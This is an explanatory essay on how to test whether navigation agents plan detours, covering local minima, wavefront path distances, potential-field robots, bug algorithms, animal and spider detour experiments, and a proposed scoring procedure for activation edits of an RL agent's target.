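An example grid has columns from x = 0 (west) to x = 6 (east) and rows from y = 1 (south) to y = 6 (north). The agent is at (3,3) and the target is at (3,6). A wall runs along y = 4 from x = 1 to x = 5, and an arm runs south from each end to y = 2, so the agent is in a pocket that opens to the south. It can move one square at a time north, south, east or west.

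If φ is the straight-line distance to the target, the agent's square has the number 3. The square to the south has 4, and the squares to the east and west have about 3.16. Only the square to the north has a lower number, and it is part of the wall. A square like (3,3), with a lower number than every open neighbour, is called a local minimum. An agent that moves only when it can lower its number will stay there forever. If it has to move, it will step sideways to 3.16 and then straight back.

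The agent can end up in the pocket even if it starts outside. Descent on straight-line distance leads to (3,3) from all the other squares in the pocket and from the five squares along its open side, at y = 1. At (1,1), for example, the agent is one step from the open column in the west, but it goes east and then north into the pocket. It reaches the target from the remaining 21 squares, so an observer who tried only those would not see it get stuck.

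### Numbering the squares from the target

Path distance can be computed by starting at the target and working outward. *Wavefront propagation algorithms* (LaValle, 2020) describes a breadth-first method for grids where every step counts equally. The target gets 0, and every open square one step away gets 1. The open neighbours of those squares get 2 if they don't yet have a number, and so on until every square with an open route to the target has a number. Sealed-off squares get infinity. The numbers pass only from one open square to the next, so they spread round walls. Each square gets its number once, so the work grows in proportion to the number of squares.

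For the example grid, the wave produces these path distances:

| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 | x = 3 | x = 4 | x = 5 | x = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y = 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| y = 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| y = 4 | 5 | wall | wall | wall | wall | wall | 5 |
| y = 3 | 6 | wall | 12 | 13 | 12 | wall | 6 |
| y = 2 | 7 | wall | 11 | 12 | 11 | wall | 7 |
| y = 1 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 |

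The agent's square is the last one to get a number, 13. All three of its open neighbours have 12, so the rule allows a step east, west or south. One of the shortest routes goes south out of the pocket, east to the edge of the grid, north to the target's row and then west. The two distances change along it as follows:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
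| Straight-line distance | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5.10 | 5.39 | 5.83 | 5 | 4.24 | 3.61 | 3.16 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Path distance | 13 | 12 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The first five steps are away steps, which raise the straight-line distance from 3 to 5.83. That distance first falls below 3 at step 11, or at step 10 on an equally short route that turns west one row earlier. The path distance falls by one at every step.

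An agent that descends on path distance can't get stuck, because each square got its number from a neighbour whose number is one lower, and the agent can always move to that neighbour. At each move it only compares at most four numbers, just as it does when it gets stuck on straight-line distance. The search for a route took place earlier, when the wave spread over the grid.

### Which explanations a detour separates

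A detour layout shows whether a field ignores obstacles or leads along open routes but, as in the earlier corridor example, it can't distinguish an agent that follows a gradient from one that plans.

An agent can get round the wall by following a field other than path distance. LaValle calls a field a navigation function if it meets three conditions. Its value is zero at the goal, it is infinite exactly where no route to the goal exists, and from every other square the rule leads to a lower number. Straight-line distance breaks the last condition at (3,3). Path distance meets all three, but so do many less accurate fields. LaValle's example is an airport terminal where gate numbers increase with distance from the exit. A passenger can find the exit without a map by walking toward lower numbers, even though gate numbers don't measure distance in metres or minutes. A pass is therefore not evidence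 that an agent has accurate path distances, because it may only have numbers that decrease along an open route.

An agent might have learned the numbers over many trips, and then it could fail Tolman's test when a familiar path closes. Its network might also compute them afresh for each maze. The spreading signal in Martinet and colleagues' rat model does this, and Bush and colleagues' Sokoban network may do something similar when it extends plans from its targets. It isn't obvious whether such a computation counts as planning. LaValle calls the finished field of numbers a plan because it determines an action for every square. But the spreading signal never compares whole sequences of actions by their consequences, which the stricter definition of planning requires.

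An agent may also leave the pocket without using any field, for instance by following the wall until it ends.

### Robots that got stuck in dead ends

Roboticists encountered local minima when they began to steer robots with imaginary forces. Khatib (1986) proposed an "artificial potential field", in which the target attracts the robot and obstacles repel it. Engineers had usually left collision avoidance to high-level planning, but Khatib moved part of it into lower-level control so that the robot could react in real time.

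Koren and Borenstein (1991), in *Potential Field Methods and Their Inherent Limitations for Mobile Robot Navigation*, used a simple version on a 125-kilogram robot called CARMEL. The target attracts the robot with a constant force. Each occupied cell on the robot's map repels it with a force that falls with the square of the distance and increases with the certainty that the cell contains an obstacle. The robot steers in the direction of the sum of these forces.

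This method takes walls into account, but it would not get the agent out of the pocket in the example grid. Suppose the target attracts the agent with a force of 1 and each wall square repels it with a force of 1/d², where d is the square's distance from the agent. At (3,3), the sideways forces cancel and the wall squares push the agent south with a force of 1.71, so it backs away. At (3,2), the southward push is only 0.96, so the agent moves north again. It comes to rest between the two squares, still in the pocket.

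Repulsion keeps a robot from hitting the wall but doesn't indicate where the wall ends. Koren and Borenstein give a U-shaped obstacle as an example of such traps, which they list among four problems they consider inherent to the method. The other three are that robots turned away from narrow openings between obstacles, swung from side to side near walls, and did the same in tight corridors.

Koren and Borenstein handled traps by adding a separate route planner, which took over when the robot was stuck. Such a robot could pass a detour test even though its usual steering would fail. Its track might resemble that of Köhler's fifteen-month-old girl, who pushed against the partition before she went round it. Koren and Borenstein later gave up potential fields altogether, mainly because of the swinging.

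Another solution is to design a field without traps. *Exact robot navigation by means of potential functions* argues that fields with a single local minimum exist for any arrangement of fixed obstacles in a bounded flat region. In *Exact robot navigation in geometrically complicated but topologically simple spaces*, Rimon and Koditschek (1990) construct such fields for a large class of obstacles. They start with a simple space, such as a disc with round holes, for which they already have a suitable field, and work out how to deform the real space, with its irregular obstacles, into the simple one. Each point of the real space gets the value of the corresponding point in the simple space, so the real field also has its only minimum at the destination. *Real-Time Obstacle Avoidance Using Harmonic Potential Functions* describes another family of fields, which have no local minima even in cluttered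 surroundings.

Rimon and Koditschek's method assumes complete knowledge of the obstacles in advance, which they call "obviously unrealistic". It also guarantees success only from "almost all" starting positions. LaValle (2020), in *Navigation function in the sense of Rimon-Koditschek*, explains that if a space has an obstacle in the middle, any smooth field on it must be level at some point other than the goal. A robot that arrived exactly there would stop. In the example grid, this could happen in the column x = 3, where the routes round the east and west sides are equally long. A slight nudge to either side would get the robot moving again, and an agent that chooses its actions at random from a set of probabilities gets such nudges often.

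### Lewin's account of direction

The psychologist Kurt Lewin described human behaviour in terms of fields of force forty years before Khatib's paper. In *Field Theory in Social Science*, Lewin (1946) wrote that an attractive goal corresponds to a force on the person at every position, and that the person moves in the direction of the combined forces. He added that when a goal is behind a U-shaped barrier, a child with a mental age of one is likely to go straight at the barrier, but a five-year-old has no difficulty going round.

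Lewin held that both children have the same tendency to move toward the goal but differ in what "toward" means to them. In his account, a direction depends on the whole path. The five-year-old sees the step away from the barrier as the start of a route to the goal, so it is a step toward the goal. The younger child isn't aware of that route, so the same step only leads away. The older child has also learned to distinguish the direction to look at the goal from the direction to walk to it.

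In the example grid, too, moving south brings the agent closer to the target when measured by path distance. An agent that goes round the wall and one that gets stuck at it can follow the same rule with different fields.

Lewin's explanation would be circular if the only evidence that a child sees the step as "toward" were that the child takes it, but Lewin also makes predictions that can be checked separately. Strong emotion should make detours harder, because it narrows the area a person considers, and standing far enough back to survey the situation should make them easier. Köhler's dog, who could not leave food right behind the fence, fits both predictions. Lewin also cites a study by Fajans in which children aged one to six kept trying longer when the goal was closer, at distances from 8 to 100 centimetres. A closer goal may attract more strongly, but Lewin points out that children with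 a distant goal may also have realized sooner that they could not get past the barrier.

### Measuring a learned distance

Researchers can examine a trained network's field directly. Swaminathan, Gondha and colleagues (2026) did this in *Direction-Conditioned Policies for Online Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* for agents that receive a goal as part of their input. They started from contrastive reinforcement learning, which trains one part of the system to distinguish the goals an agent went on to reach from other goals. During this training, an encoder learns to turn every position into a list of 64 numbers. The distance between two lists serves as a learned distance between the positions.

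In the standard method, the part of the network that chooses actions gets the goal's raw coordinates. If the goal is behind a wall, the difference between these and the agent's coordinates points through the wall. Swaminathan and colleagues' new method instead gives that part the direction and distance to the goal in the encoder's space. These might reflect the open routes because the encoder learned from the agent's actual movements.

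To check this, they trained agents to push a point around a U-shaped maze and computed the true shortest paths on a fine grid. They took 2,336 pairs of positions where heading straight for the goal conflicted with the best first move, and tested whether the learned distance fell most steeply in the direction of a best first move. After 10 million training steps, it did for 70.9% of pairs with the new method and 64.7% with the standard one, averaged over five training runs each.

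The 6.2-point difference between the methods is not reliable. The standard deviation across runs was 4.5 percentage points for the new method and 10.1 for the standard one. If we treat the runs as independent, the difference is only about 1.25 standard errors, so another five runs could easily reverse it.

Swaminathan and colleagues do not report a chance level, so it is also hard to tell how good either score is. Straight-line distance should score close to zero, since they selected pairs for which it points the wrong way. But an arrow pointing in a random direction would sometimes be right, because their grid allows moves in eight directions and there is often more than one best first move.

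| What counts as pointing the right way | Chance with one best move | Chance with two adjacent best moves |
|---|---|---|
| A best move is the closest of the eight directions | 12.5% | 25% |
| The arrow is within 90 degrees of a best move | 50% | 62.5% |

Both methods score far above chance under the stricter criterion, but under the looser one the standard method could be close to chance and the new method only moderately better. The scores therefore suggest that the new method's field reflects the walls, but they would be much easier to interpret alongside a score for randomly chosen directions on the same 2,336 pairs.

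The distances themselves give clearer evidence. Over 100,128 pairs of positions, the new method's learned distance had a rank correlation of 0.756 with path distance and 0.690 with straight-line distance. The standard method's correlations were 0.471 and 0.456. The new method had the higher correlation with path distance in all five runs. Its field evidently reflected some of the effect of the walls, but it still had many errors in local direction despite ordering distances well overall.

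Such errors matter in a detour because one square where the field slopes the wrong way can trap an agent. If each step had a 70.9% chance of being right, independently of the others, an agent would get all five steps away from the target in the example grid right only about 18% of the time. Real errors probably cluster, so the 18% figure is only an illustration.

Swaminathan and colleagues' agents did not have to follow the gradient, however, and the more accurate field did not make them better at the maze. Average success over training was 0.847 with the new method and 0.846 with the standard one. The agents did use the direction they received. In a U-shaped maze with a simulated wheeled robot, reversing that direction and changing nothing else reduced success from 45.8% to 0.2%.

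Better distances may not help, even if they are exact. In *Dual Goal Representations*, Park, Mann and Levine (2025) represent a goal by the path distances to it from all other positions. In the example grid, the target's representation would be the numbers in the table of path distances. They proved that this representation contains enough information for an agent to act optimally, and a learned approximation of it improved performance on a range of tasks.

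In *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) then replaced the learned distances with exact ones, computed by breadth-first search from a set of landmarks. Across nine comparisons in simulated mazes, the exact distances clearly helped in two, hurt in one and made no clear difference in six. In one large maze, the researchers also added so much noise to the longer distances that far-off goals tended to appear in reverse order. The success rate fell by about five or six percentage points, within the margin of error. The agents apparently did not depend much on the path distances they were given.

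Information about the agent's own position made a much larger difference. When Sakib and colleagues added a more detailed encoding of the agent's coordinates to its input, one method's success in the same maze rose from 32% to 84%. This makes sense if an agent has to tell nearby positions apart before it can act on how their distances to the goal differ. An activation edit that moves a target changes only what the network represents about the goal, so if the edited agent fails at a wall, the cause may be how the network represents the agent's own position.

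## Can an agent pass a detour test without planning?

An agent can leave a dead end without planning if it follows up-to-date path distances, but it needs information about which routes are open. With less information, an agent may still reach its target by following a wall, wandering until nothing is in the way, abandoning the direct route after enough failures, or repeating a route from memory. Each of these methods also leads to errors that a planner with a clear view of the layout would not make.

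### Following the wall

In *Path-Planning Strategies for a Point Mobile Automaton Moving Amidst Unknown Obstacles of Arbitrary Shape* (1987), Vladimir Lumelsky and Alexander Stepanov described two rules, Bug1 and Bug2, for a robot that has no map. The robot has its own coordinates and the target's, but it detects an obstacle only by touching it. Roboticists now call rules of this type bug algorithms.

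Under Bug2, the robot moves along the straight line from its start to the target. When it hits an obstacle, it always turns to the same side, say left, and follows the obstacle's edge. It leaves the edge when it meets the original line again at a point closer to the target than where it hit the obstacle. Under Bug1, the robot goes all the way round the obstacle, returns to the point on the edge closest to the target, and leaves from there. Lumelsky and Stepanov proved that either rule takes the robot to any target it can reach, as long as the surface is flat and the obstacles are finite.

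In the example grid, the agent starts in a pocket directly south of the target. An agent using Bug2 touches the wall, turns left and follows it west, down the inside of the western arm, round the end and up the outside. It meets its original line again at (3,5), just above the wall, and steps to the target. This takes 13 moves, the length of the shortest route, so a perfect planner could have taken the same path. Bug1 would take 37 moves, because the agent would first make a full circuit of the wall.

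A pass therefore rules out local attraction alone, but not local attraction combined with wall-following. A Bug2 agent uses the target's position to determine when to stop following a wall, but never considers where the wall leads.

We can expose the habit by adding another wall square at (0,4), which closes the gap between the wall and the western edge of the grid. The shortest route still takes 13 moves, but it must now go round the east side. The agent that turns left takes 23 moves, because it goes west into the new dead end, comes back along the southern edge and then goes up the east side. An agent that turns right would take the shortest route here by luck, so a fair test closes the west side in half of the layouts and the east side in the other half.

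### Wandering until the way is clear

An animal can also reach the end of a barrier by luck, as some of Köhler's hens did. Kabadayi and colleagues suggest that this might happen when an animal bumps into the barrier several times, gets frustrated and walks away.

An agent that starts in the pocket and moves to a randomly chosen open neighbour at every step takes about 186 moves on average to reach the target. It can get there sooner if it stops wandering once it reaches the column at either edge of the grid, where local attraction works again. Random steps take it to one of these columns in 37.5 moves on average, and attraction then brings it to the target in eight more. It would therefore need about 46 moves on average, and would pass any test with a generous time limit. Its last eight moves would look as purposeful as the final run of Köhler's hens.

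An agent that reached the target by wandering at random would take a very different number of moves from run to run, and it would wander the same way with no target in the grid. Experimenters can also make success by luck less likely by offering several exits, only some of which lead to the goal. If half do, an animal that chooses at random will be wrong half the time.

### Giving up the direct route little by little

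In 1938, Clark Hull explained detours as a result of learning. As Kabadayi and colleagues summarize his account, the direct and indirect paths each have a certain strength. At first the direct path is stronger, so the animal runs at the barrier. Each failed attempt weakens the direct path, until the indirect path is stronger and the animal goes round.

For example, suppose the direct path has a strength of 10, the indirect path has a strength of 6, and each bump takes 1 off the direct path. After five bumps, the direct path is down to 5 and the animal makes the detour. If the direct path has recovered to 8 by the next day, three bumps are enough. The animal has improved without ever working out a route.

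This account predicts that an animal will improve over trials, as Kabadayi and colleagues found in many studies. It doesn't predict that an animal with no relevant experience will take the detour at once. Some species did well from their first trials, and in some studies the animals improved suddenly after one success. Regolin and colleagues suggested that their chicks improved so quickly because they had lost their fear of the unfamiliar box. If so, the improvement is irrelevant to the dispute about learning.

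Under Hull's account, too, an animal can reach the target on its first trial if it has time to bump into the barrier often enough. A scorer should therefore record whether the animal tried the direct path first, as well as whether it reached the target.

Hull's process requires something in the agent to change after each failure. A policy network with fixed weights and no memory gives the same action probabilities for the same picture of a maze, however often the agent has hit the wall. In such a network, the process can't happen during a test, but it could have happened during training, when failures did change the weights. A network that carries information from one step to the next could also learn to give up a blocked direction within a single run.

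### Repeating an old route

An agent that has often made a detour may simply repeat it. Edward Thorndike found that chickens that had used a detour 75 to 80 times tended to ignore a shortcut when one became available. Dogs have the same difficulty, especially if they learned the detour by watching a person.

Habit can also make detours harder. Experimenters let animals use a gap in a barrier several times, then closed it. Dogs and squirrel monkeys became worse at going round the barrier, but dingoes went round it as efficiently as before.

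Opening a shortcut is a good test for a habit, but it shows only how the animal is choosing at the time of the test. A dog that ignores the shortcut on its twentieth trial may have worked out the detour on its first trial.

### The robots in the chicks' box

After leaving the corridor, most of Regolin and colleagues' chicks turned toward the side of the box with the hidden cylinder, which seemed to show that they remembered where it was. Richard Walker and Orazio Miglino repeated the experiment with simulated robots. Like the chicks, each robot could go to any of four compartments, two of which led to the goal. Kabadayi and colleagues report that 22 of 24 robots chose correctly. Robots choosing at random would do that well only about once in 56,000 experiments.

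The robots had no built-in map and no stored position for the goal. Walker and Miglino produced them by artificial evolution, in which a program tests a population of neural networks, copies the ones that score best, and makes small random changes to the copies. They gave the networks a structure that could not hold a map, and they rewarded exploration as well as successful detours. The resulting robots found their way by exploring, guided by their sensors and the walls of the box.

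A robot that only follows walls can make the turn that seemed to require a memory of the goal. After turning away from the window, it goes back down the corridor, keeping to the wall on one side. At the opening halfway along, it follows the end of the wall round and comes out heading back toward the window's side of the box. This works on the left and on the right. Because there are four compartments, luck can't explain the robots' success, but a rule that happens to suit the shape of the box still could.

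Memory can also help an agent make a detour without storing the target's position. Miglino, Denaro and colleagues (1998), in *Detour behavior in evolving robots*, compared evolved networks with and without memory units on a detour task. The networks with memory did better. Their memory units supplied a changing internal signal, which was enough to keep the right movements going while the sensors detected nothing useful.

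Ponticorvo, Walker and Miglino (2007), in *Evolutionary Robotics as a Tool to Investigate Spatial Cognition*, conclude from work of this type that coordination between sensing and movement may be enough to produce complex spatial behaviour. This is reasonable as a claim about what is possible, but, as Kabadayi and colleagues point out, it doesn't tell us how chicks solve the problem. The comparison is also uneven, because the chicks were two days old, whereas the robots had been selected for making detours. An agent trained by reinforcement learning is more like the robots, because if it met dead ends in training, it has already made detours before its first run in a new maze.

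### Do jumping spiders plan?

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders with brains the size of a pinhead. They hunt other spiders, often by roundabout routes. An early theory was that when a jumping spider has no straight path to its prey, it heads for one object after another, each of which brings it closer. A spider that did this could not begin by walking away from the prey.

In *Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes*, Tarsitano and Jackson (1997) tested 624 spiders that had never made a detour in an experiment. Each spider started on a raised platform, from which it could see a lure, a dead spider, at the end of one of two bent rods. It had to climb down, lose sight of the lure and walk to the foot of a rod. In some of the 12 set-ups, the correct rod began on the opposite side of the platform from the lure, and the spider had to pass the start of the wrong one.

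The spiders that chose a rod usually chose correctly. Tarsitano and Jackson compared six pairs of set-ups that differed only in which rod had the lure, and in five of the pairs the lure's position clearly affected the choice. There was no barrier, so the spiders could not have succeeded by following a wall. But many spiders chose neither rod, and most of those wandered about before leaving. Of the spiders that chose the correct rod, 35% gave up before the end.

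A later experiment gave a much clearer result. Cross and Jackson (2016), in *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, tested 15 species of spider-eating jumping spiders on a tower on a platform surrounded by water, which these spiders avoid. From the top, a spider could see two boxes, one containing prey, and the walkway that led to each. It then had to climb down and walk away from the prey to reach the correct walkway. Cross, Carvell and colleagues (2020), in *Arthropod Intelligence?*, add that the experimenters emptied both boxes once the spider had left the tower. Each spider had one trial and had never seen the apparatus before. In total, 251 spiders took the correct walkway and only 15 took the other one.

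This design rules out most explanations that do not involve planning. Each spider was tested only once, so it can't have improved with practice or repeated an earlier route, and random wandering would have led about half of the spiders to the wrong walkway. Cross and Jackson concluded that the spiders planned their detours using an internal representation.

Barrett (2011), in *Small Brains, Smart Behavior*, had already offered a simpler explanation for earlier experiments of this type. Before a spider sets off, it turns slowly from side to side and looks at parts of the apparatus. Its gaze tends to follow any horizontal line away from the prey until the line ends, and then the spider turns back toward the prey. As a result, it looks longest at the ramp without a gap and at the pole that supports it. It then heads for whatever it has looked at most. According to Barrett, the spider doesn't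 need to know what a gap is, or that a gap would stop it from reaching the prey.

Barrett also describes an experiment in which spiders started from a small hole and could see only part of the apparatus. They were as likely to head for a pole that led nowhere as for the right one, and they corrected their course on the way. Barrett takes this to confirm that spiders don't plan. But an animal that can't see the layout can't plan a route through it, so the result is weak evidence about whether spiders plan when they start on top of a tower.

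Barrett's two rules are a better challenge, and they could also explain the 251 correct choices. A spider on the tower could trace the walkway back from the prey with its eyes, then remember which end to walk to. It wouldn't need to remember the prey, so removing the prey would make no difference. This resembles the method of numbering squares outward from the target, because both start at the goal and follow the open connections back. Barrett accepts that one may call this planning, but says it is very different from what people usually mean by the word. It is not planning by the definition used for the Sokoban agent, because the spider never predicts and compares the consequences of different sequences of actions. But it isn't local attraction either, since the spider's first steps depend on how distant parts of the route connect.

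Other evidence suggests that the spiders do remember their prey. Cross and colleagues describe an experiment in which spiders saw a number of prey from one tower and looked again from a second tower near the end of a detour. They were less likely to finish the detour if the number of prey had changed from one to two or from two to one, even though up to 21 minutes had passed. A spider that remembered only which pole to walk to would have had no reason to stop. This is good evidence that the spiders store a goal, but they could do that without planning.

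In *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, Cross and Jackson (2019) also tested whether the spiders take a detour only when they need one. A winding walkway always led to the prey, and half of the spiders also had a direct causeway across the water.

| What the spider saw from the tower | Went straight toward the box | Went to the start of the walkway |
|---|---|---|
| Prey, with a causeway | 49 | 11 |
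| Prey, no causeway | 22 | 38 |

When the box contained pieces of leaf instead of prey, none of the 49 spiders tested took the walkway, so a liking for walkways or for exploring doesn't explain the detours. The causeway also had a large effect, so the spiders were not following a fixed habit of going the long way. But 22 of the 60 spiders without a causeway went straight to the edge of the water, as local attraction predicts. The 60 exclude spiders that left the apparatus or took an indirect path to their choice, so the figures describe only the more decisive animals. Tracing a line back from the prey could produce this whole pattern, because the line would lead along the causeway if there was one and along the walkway if there wasn't.

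### Octopuses in a corridor

In a similar test, an octopus sees a crab through a window, enters a corridor with opaque walls and chooses left or right at the far end. Kabadayi and colleagues report that octopuses succeed in about three out of four trials. *Short-Term Learning and Interocular Transfer in Detour Experiments with Octopuses* covers 1,071 trials, and the octopus finished a detour, correctly or not, in 883 of them. Octopuses that finished within 20 or 30 seconds of entering the corridor rarely made a mistake, but errors became more frequent the longer they spent in the maze.

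This suggests that the octopus keeps some record of which side the crab was on, and that the record fades. But the record might be a memory of where the crab is, or only a tendency to stay close to one wall. The octopuses also had repeated trials, so they could have learned the turn. The spider experiments are stronger evidence because they gave each spider one trial and no wall to follow.

### Controls that separate these explanations

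Two small changes to the example grid can distinguish several types of agent. One closes the west side with a wall square at (0,4), as before. The other opens a shortcut by removing the wall square directly north of the agent. The table gives the number of moves each agent needs.

| Agent | Original pocket | West side closed | Shortcut open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local attraction | Never arrives | Never arrives | 3 |
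| Bug2, turning left | 13 | 23 | 3 |
| Stored route round the west side | 13 | Never arrives | 13 |
| Up-to-date path distances, or planning | 13 | 13 | 3 |

Three of the four agents get the same result in the original pocket, but no two agents have the same results across all three layouts. An agent that wandered at random would stand out because its results would vary widely.

The shortcut is informative only together with the other layouts, because an agent driven by local attraction takes it as readily as a planner does. Removing the target is a useful control, like the leaf pieces in the spider experiments. If the agent still leaves the pocket by the same route, the target was not the reason it left.

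Every corridor in a maze has walls that an agent could follow, so removing them is harder than it was for Tarsitano and Jackson, who built their routes from isolated rods. The best alternative is to arrange the walls so that following either the left or the right wall leads through long dead ends, while the open route is short.

Scoring only the first trial excludes learning during the test, but earlier experience can still matter, as it did for the evolved robots. First trials are also useful because some evidence of planning mostly disappears with practice. Kabadayi and colleagues describe how rats at an unfamiliar choice point pause and look back and forth between the paths, while cells in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory and navigation, represent places farther along each one. This is closer to direct evidence of planning than any route a rat takes through a maze.

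## How should a detour test of an edited target be built and scored?

Nobody appears to have published a procedure for giving an edited agent a detour test, so the procedure below is a proposal. The test compares how well an activation edit works in a layout with an obstacle and in a similar layout without one. Most of the controls come from the animal experiments, and the score comes from research on language models.

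### Choosing the layouts

The number of away steps and the greatest added distance together describe how severely a layout tests for local attraction. The greatest added distance is how much farther from the target, in a straight line, the agent has to go than it was at the start. The pocket in the example grid requires five away steps and has a greatest added distance of 2.83. Both numbers are needed because a corridor that winds from side to side on its way to the target can contain ten away steps without taking the agent a full square farther from the target than it started.

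*Fixed β-VAE Encoding for Curious Exploration in Sparse Reward 3D Environments* (Lehuger and Crosby, 2021) graded detours in a similar way. It used Animal-AI, a simulated arena for testing AI agents with tasks from animal psychology. The agent started in one quadrant of an X-shaped maze, and the food was in another. When the maze's arms were longer, the agent had to go farther from the food before it could approach it.

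Each detour layout needs a matching open layout, with the same start and target but a route that never leads away from the target. On an open floor, experimenters can remove the obstacle. In a maze, removing a wall creates a loop, and a network trained only on mazes without loops, as the cheese-seeking mouse was, might handle one badly. Experimenters can avoid this by closing another passage on the loop.

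The open layout also has a shorter route, which could make the edit look better there regardless of any attraction. Suppose an agent takes each step correctly with probability 0.99 if the target is real and 0.97 if it is edited, and any mistake ends the run. Over three steps, the agent with the edited target succeeds 94% as often as one with the real target. Over 13 steps, it succeeds only 77% as often, even though it isn't drawn toward a wall. A second open layout, with a target 13 steps away and no away steps, would show how much of a drop comes from length alone.

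### Applying the edit and recording the run

A network computes new activations for every observation, so experimenters have to apply the edit at every step, with the same target and strength. This is easy if the edit marks a place in the maze. It is harder if they copy activations from another run, because the copy may also encode where the agent was in that run. If the copied activations still encode the starting position, the agent could fail for that reason alone. The safest solution is to make a new copy for each step, with the agent on the same square in both runs. For one of their edits, Mini and colleagues recorded activations with and without cheese, with the mouse at the start both times, and used only the difference.

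Experimenters should choose the edit's strength on layouts they don't use for scoring. Mini and colleagues tuned the strength of their edit by hand on a single maze.

Experimenters should start by recording the probability of each possible first move. If the network has no memory, they can also put the agent on every open square and record its action probabilities, as Mini and colleagues did to map their mouse's choices. If the arrows on the map lead into the pocket from all sides, the agent will get stuck there. Experimenters can also use the map to calculate the agent's chance of success without running it thousands of times.

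The whole route matters too, because an agent may take one step back from a wall and then return to it. The test should record how many steps away the agent took before it first turned back, and how many moves it needed in total. It should also limit the number of moves. Arghal and colleagues stopped their language model after 1.5 times the length of the shortest route, which would allow 19 moves in the pocket. An agent wandering at random would rarely reach the target within that limit.

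*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) advises researchers who alter activations to use several measures, including a continuous one. If an edit raises the probability of the first step away from the target from 1% to 30% but the agent still gets stuck later, a success rate alone could miss the change.

A continuous measure can also mislead. Mini and colleagues used the "normalized path probability", which is the geometric mean of the probabilities of all the steps on the direct route to a target. This measure doesn't fall just because a route is long. But suppose an agent takes the first step of a 13-step route with probability 0.05 and each of the other 12 with probability 0.95. The normalized path probability is 0.76, yet the agent has less than a 3% chance of completing the route without a mistake. In a detour test, the difficult steps come at the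 beginning, so experimenters should report the probabilities of those steps separately.

### The four runs

Every detour layout needs four kinds of run, each repeated many times. One is a real-target control, in which the unedited agent runs with the actual target object placed at the location the edit points to.

| Run | Obstacle | Real object | Explanation it can exclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited agent | Present | None | The agent goes there anyway |
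| Edited agent | Present | None | Local attraction alone, if the agent arrives |
| Real-target control | Present | At the target | The agent cannot solve this layout |
| Edit with the obstacle removed | Removed | None | The edit does not work for this target |

The real object should be absent from the edited runs because it would compete with the edited target. Mini and colleagues removed the cheese for this kind of comparison. In 100 mazes, they compared the unedited network, the edited network, and the unedited network with real cheese at the target, which comes close to three of the four runs. But they grouped the targets by distance from the mouse's usual path and did not separate out the targets whose route begins by leading away from them.

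The real-target control is essential because trained agents often fail at detours even when the food is real. Lehuger and Crosby report that the best entry in a 2019 competition solved only 12 of Animal-AI's 36 detour tasks.

It helps to add a sham edit, which encodes the target where the real object already is and so should change nothing. Mini and colleagues did something similar when they replaced the activations that track the cheese with ones from another maze. The mouse's most probable move at a fork changed in 11% of cases when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, compared with 40% when it was elsewhere. Some of an edit's effect can therefore come from disturbing the network. If a sham edit makes an agent fail detours that it usually passes, a failure with the real edit is weak evidence of attraction.

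### When the agent already drifts the right way

Many agents have a default direction. The mouse that Mini and colleagues studied starts at the bottom left and tends to head for the top right when there is no cheese nearby. Suppose the edited target is just to its left, behind a wall, and the way round starts by going right and up. The mouse would take those steps away from the target even without the edit. Once it had cleared the wall, local attraction would be enough to bring it to the target, and it would seem to have passed the test.

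The away steps should therefore go against the drift, which for this mouse means down or to the left. Experimenters can check this by running the unedited agent, which should rarely take the first away step.

If the agent then fails, it may have been following its drift instead of being attracted to the target. A layout can help separate these explanations if the drift and the target would lead the agent to different walls. Suppose an agent in the example grid drifts east, and an extra wall square at (6,4) closes the east side, so the only way round is to the west. An agent attracted to the target will stay at (3,3), directly south of it, while an agent following its drift will end up at (4,3), against the eastern arm of the pocket.

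Rotating and mirroring the layouts would balance out any preference for one direction, as long as the network can handle the new versions. Arghal and colleagues rotated, reflected and transposed their language model's grids, and swapped the start with the goal. None of these changes significantly affected its performance across 300 pairs of grids.

Fewer rotations and reflections work for the mouse, because it always starts in the same corner and most of them would move that corner. A reflection across the diagonal from bottom left to top right keeps both corners in place and swaps "up" with "right". This balances those two directions but does not reverse the drift. A better way to get away steps that lead down or left is to start the mouse partway through a maze, on a square like those it crossed in training. After any of these changes, the real-target control should succeed about as often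 as before. If it doesn't, the network can't handle the new layout.

### Calculating the score

Let U be the unedited agent's success rate, E the edited agent's, and R the rate in the real-target control. The score is

score = (E − U) / (R − U)

The score is 0 if the edit makes no difference and 1 if the edit works as well as the real object. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) use the same formula with a different measure. They run a language model on an altered prompt, restore some activations from the original run, and divide the improvement by the gap between the altered and original runs.

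The numbers in this example are invented:

| Layout | Unedited | Edited | Real target | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80 |
| Detour | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.75 = 0.40 |

The obstacle lowers the success rate by only 0.10 when the target is real, so the agent can get round it. With the edited target, the rate falls by 0.40 and the score halves. The edit therefore lacks something that the real object provides, mainly when there is an obstacle. If the second open layout shows that the longer route doesn't explain the drop, local attraction becomes the leading explanation for many of the failures.

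An edited agent can score 0.40 by succeeding every time in 40% of the layouts and never in the others, or by succeeding 40% of the time in each layout, so the score doesn't mean that 40% of its behaviour is pursuit. In the first case, experimenters should look for what the successful layouts have in common, such as a target farther behind the wall. In the second, the agent may be close to undecided at the first step.

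With 100 runs for each success rate, all in different mazes, the 95% intervals would be roughly 0.68 to 0.92 for the open score and 0.26 to 0.54 for the detour score, so the drop would be hard to attribute to chance. A hundred runs in one maze would be much weaker evidence, because they would mostly show how the agent behaves in that maze.

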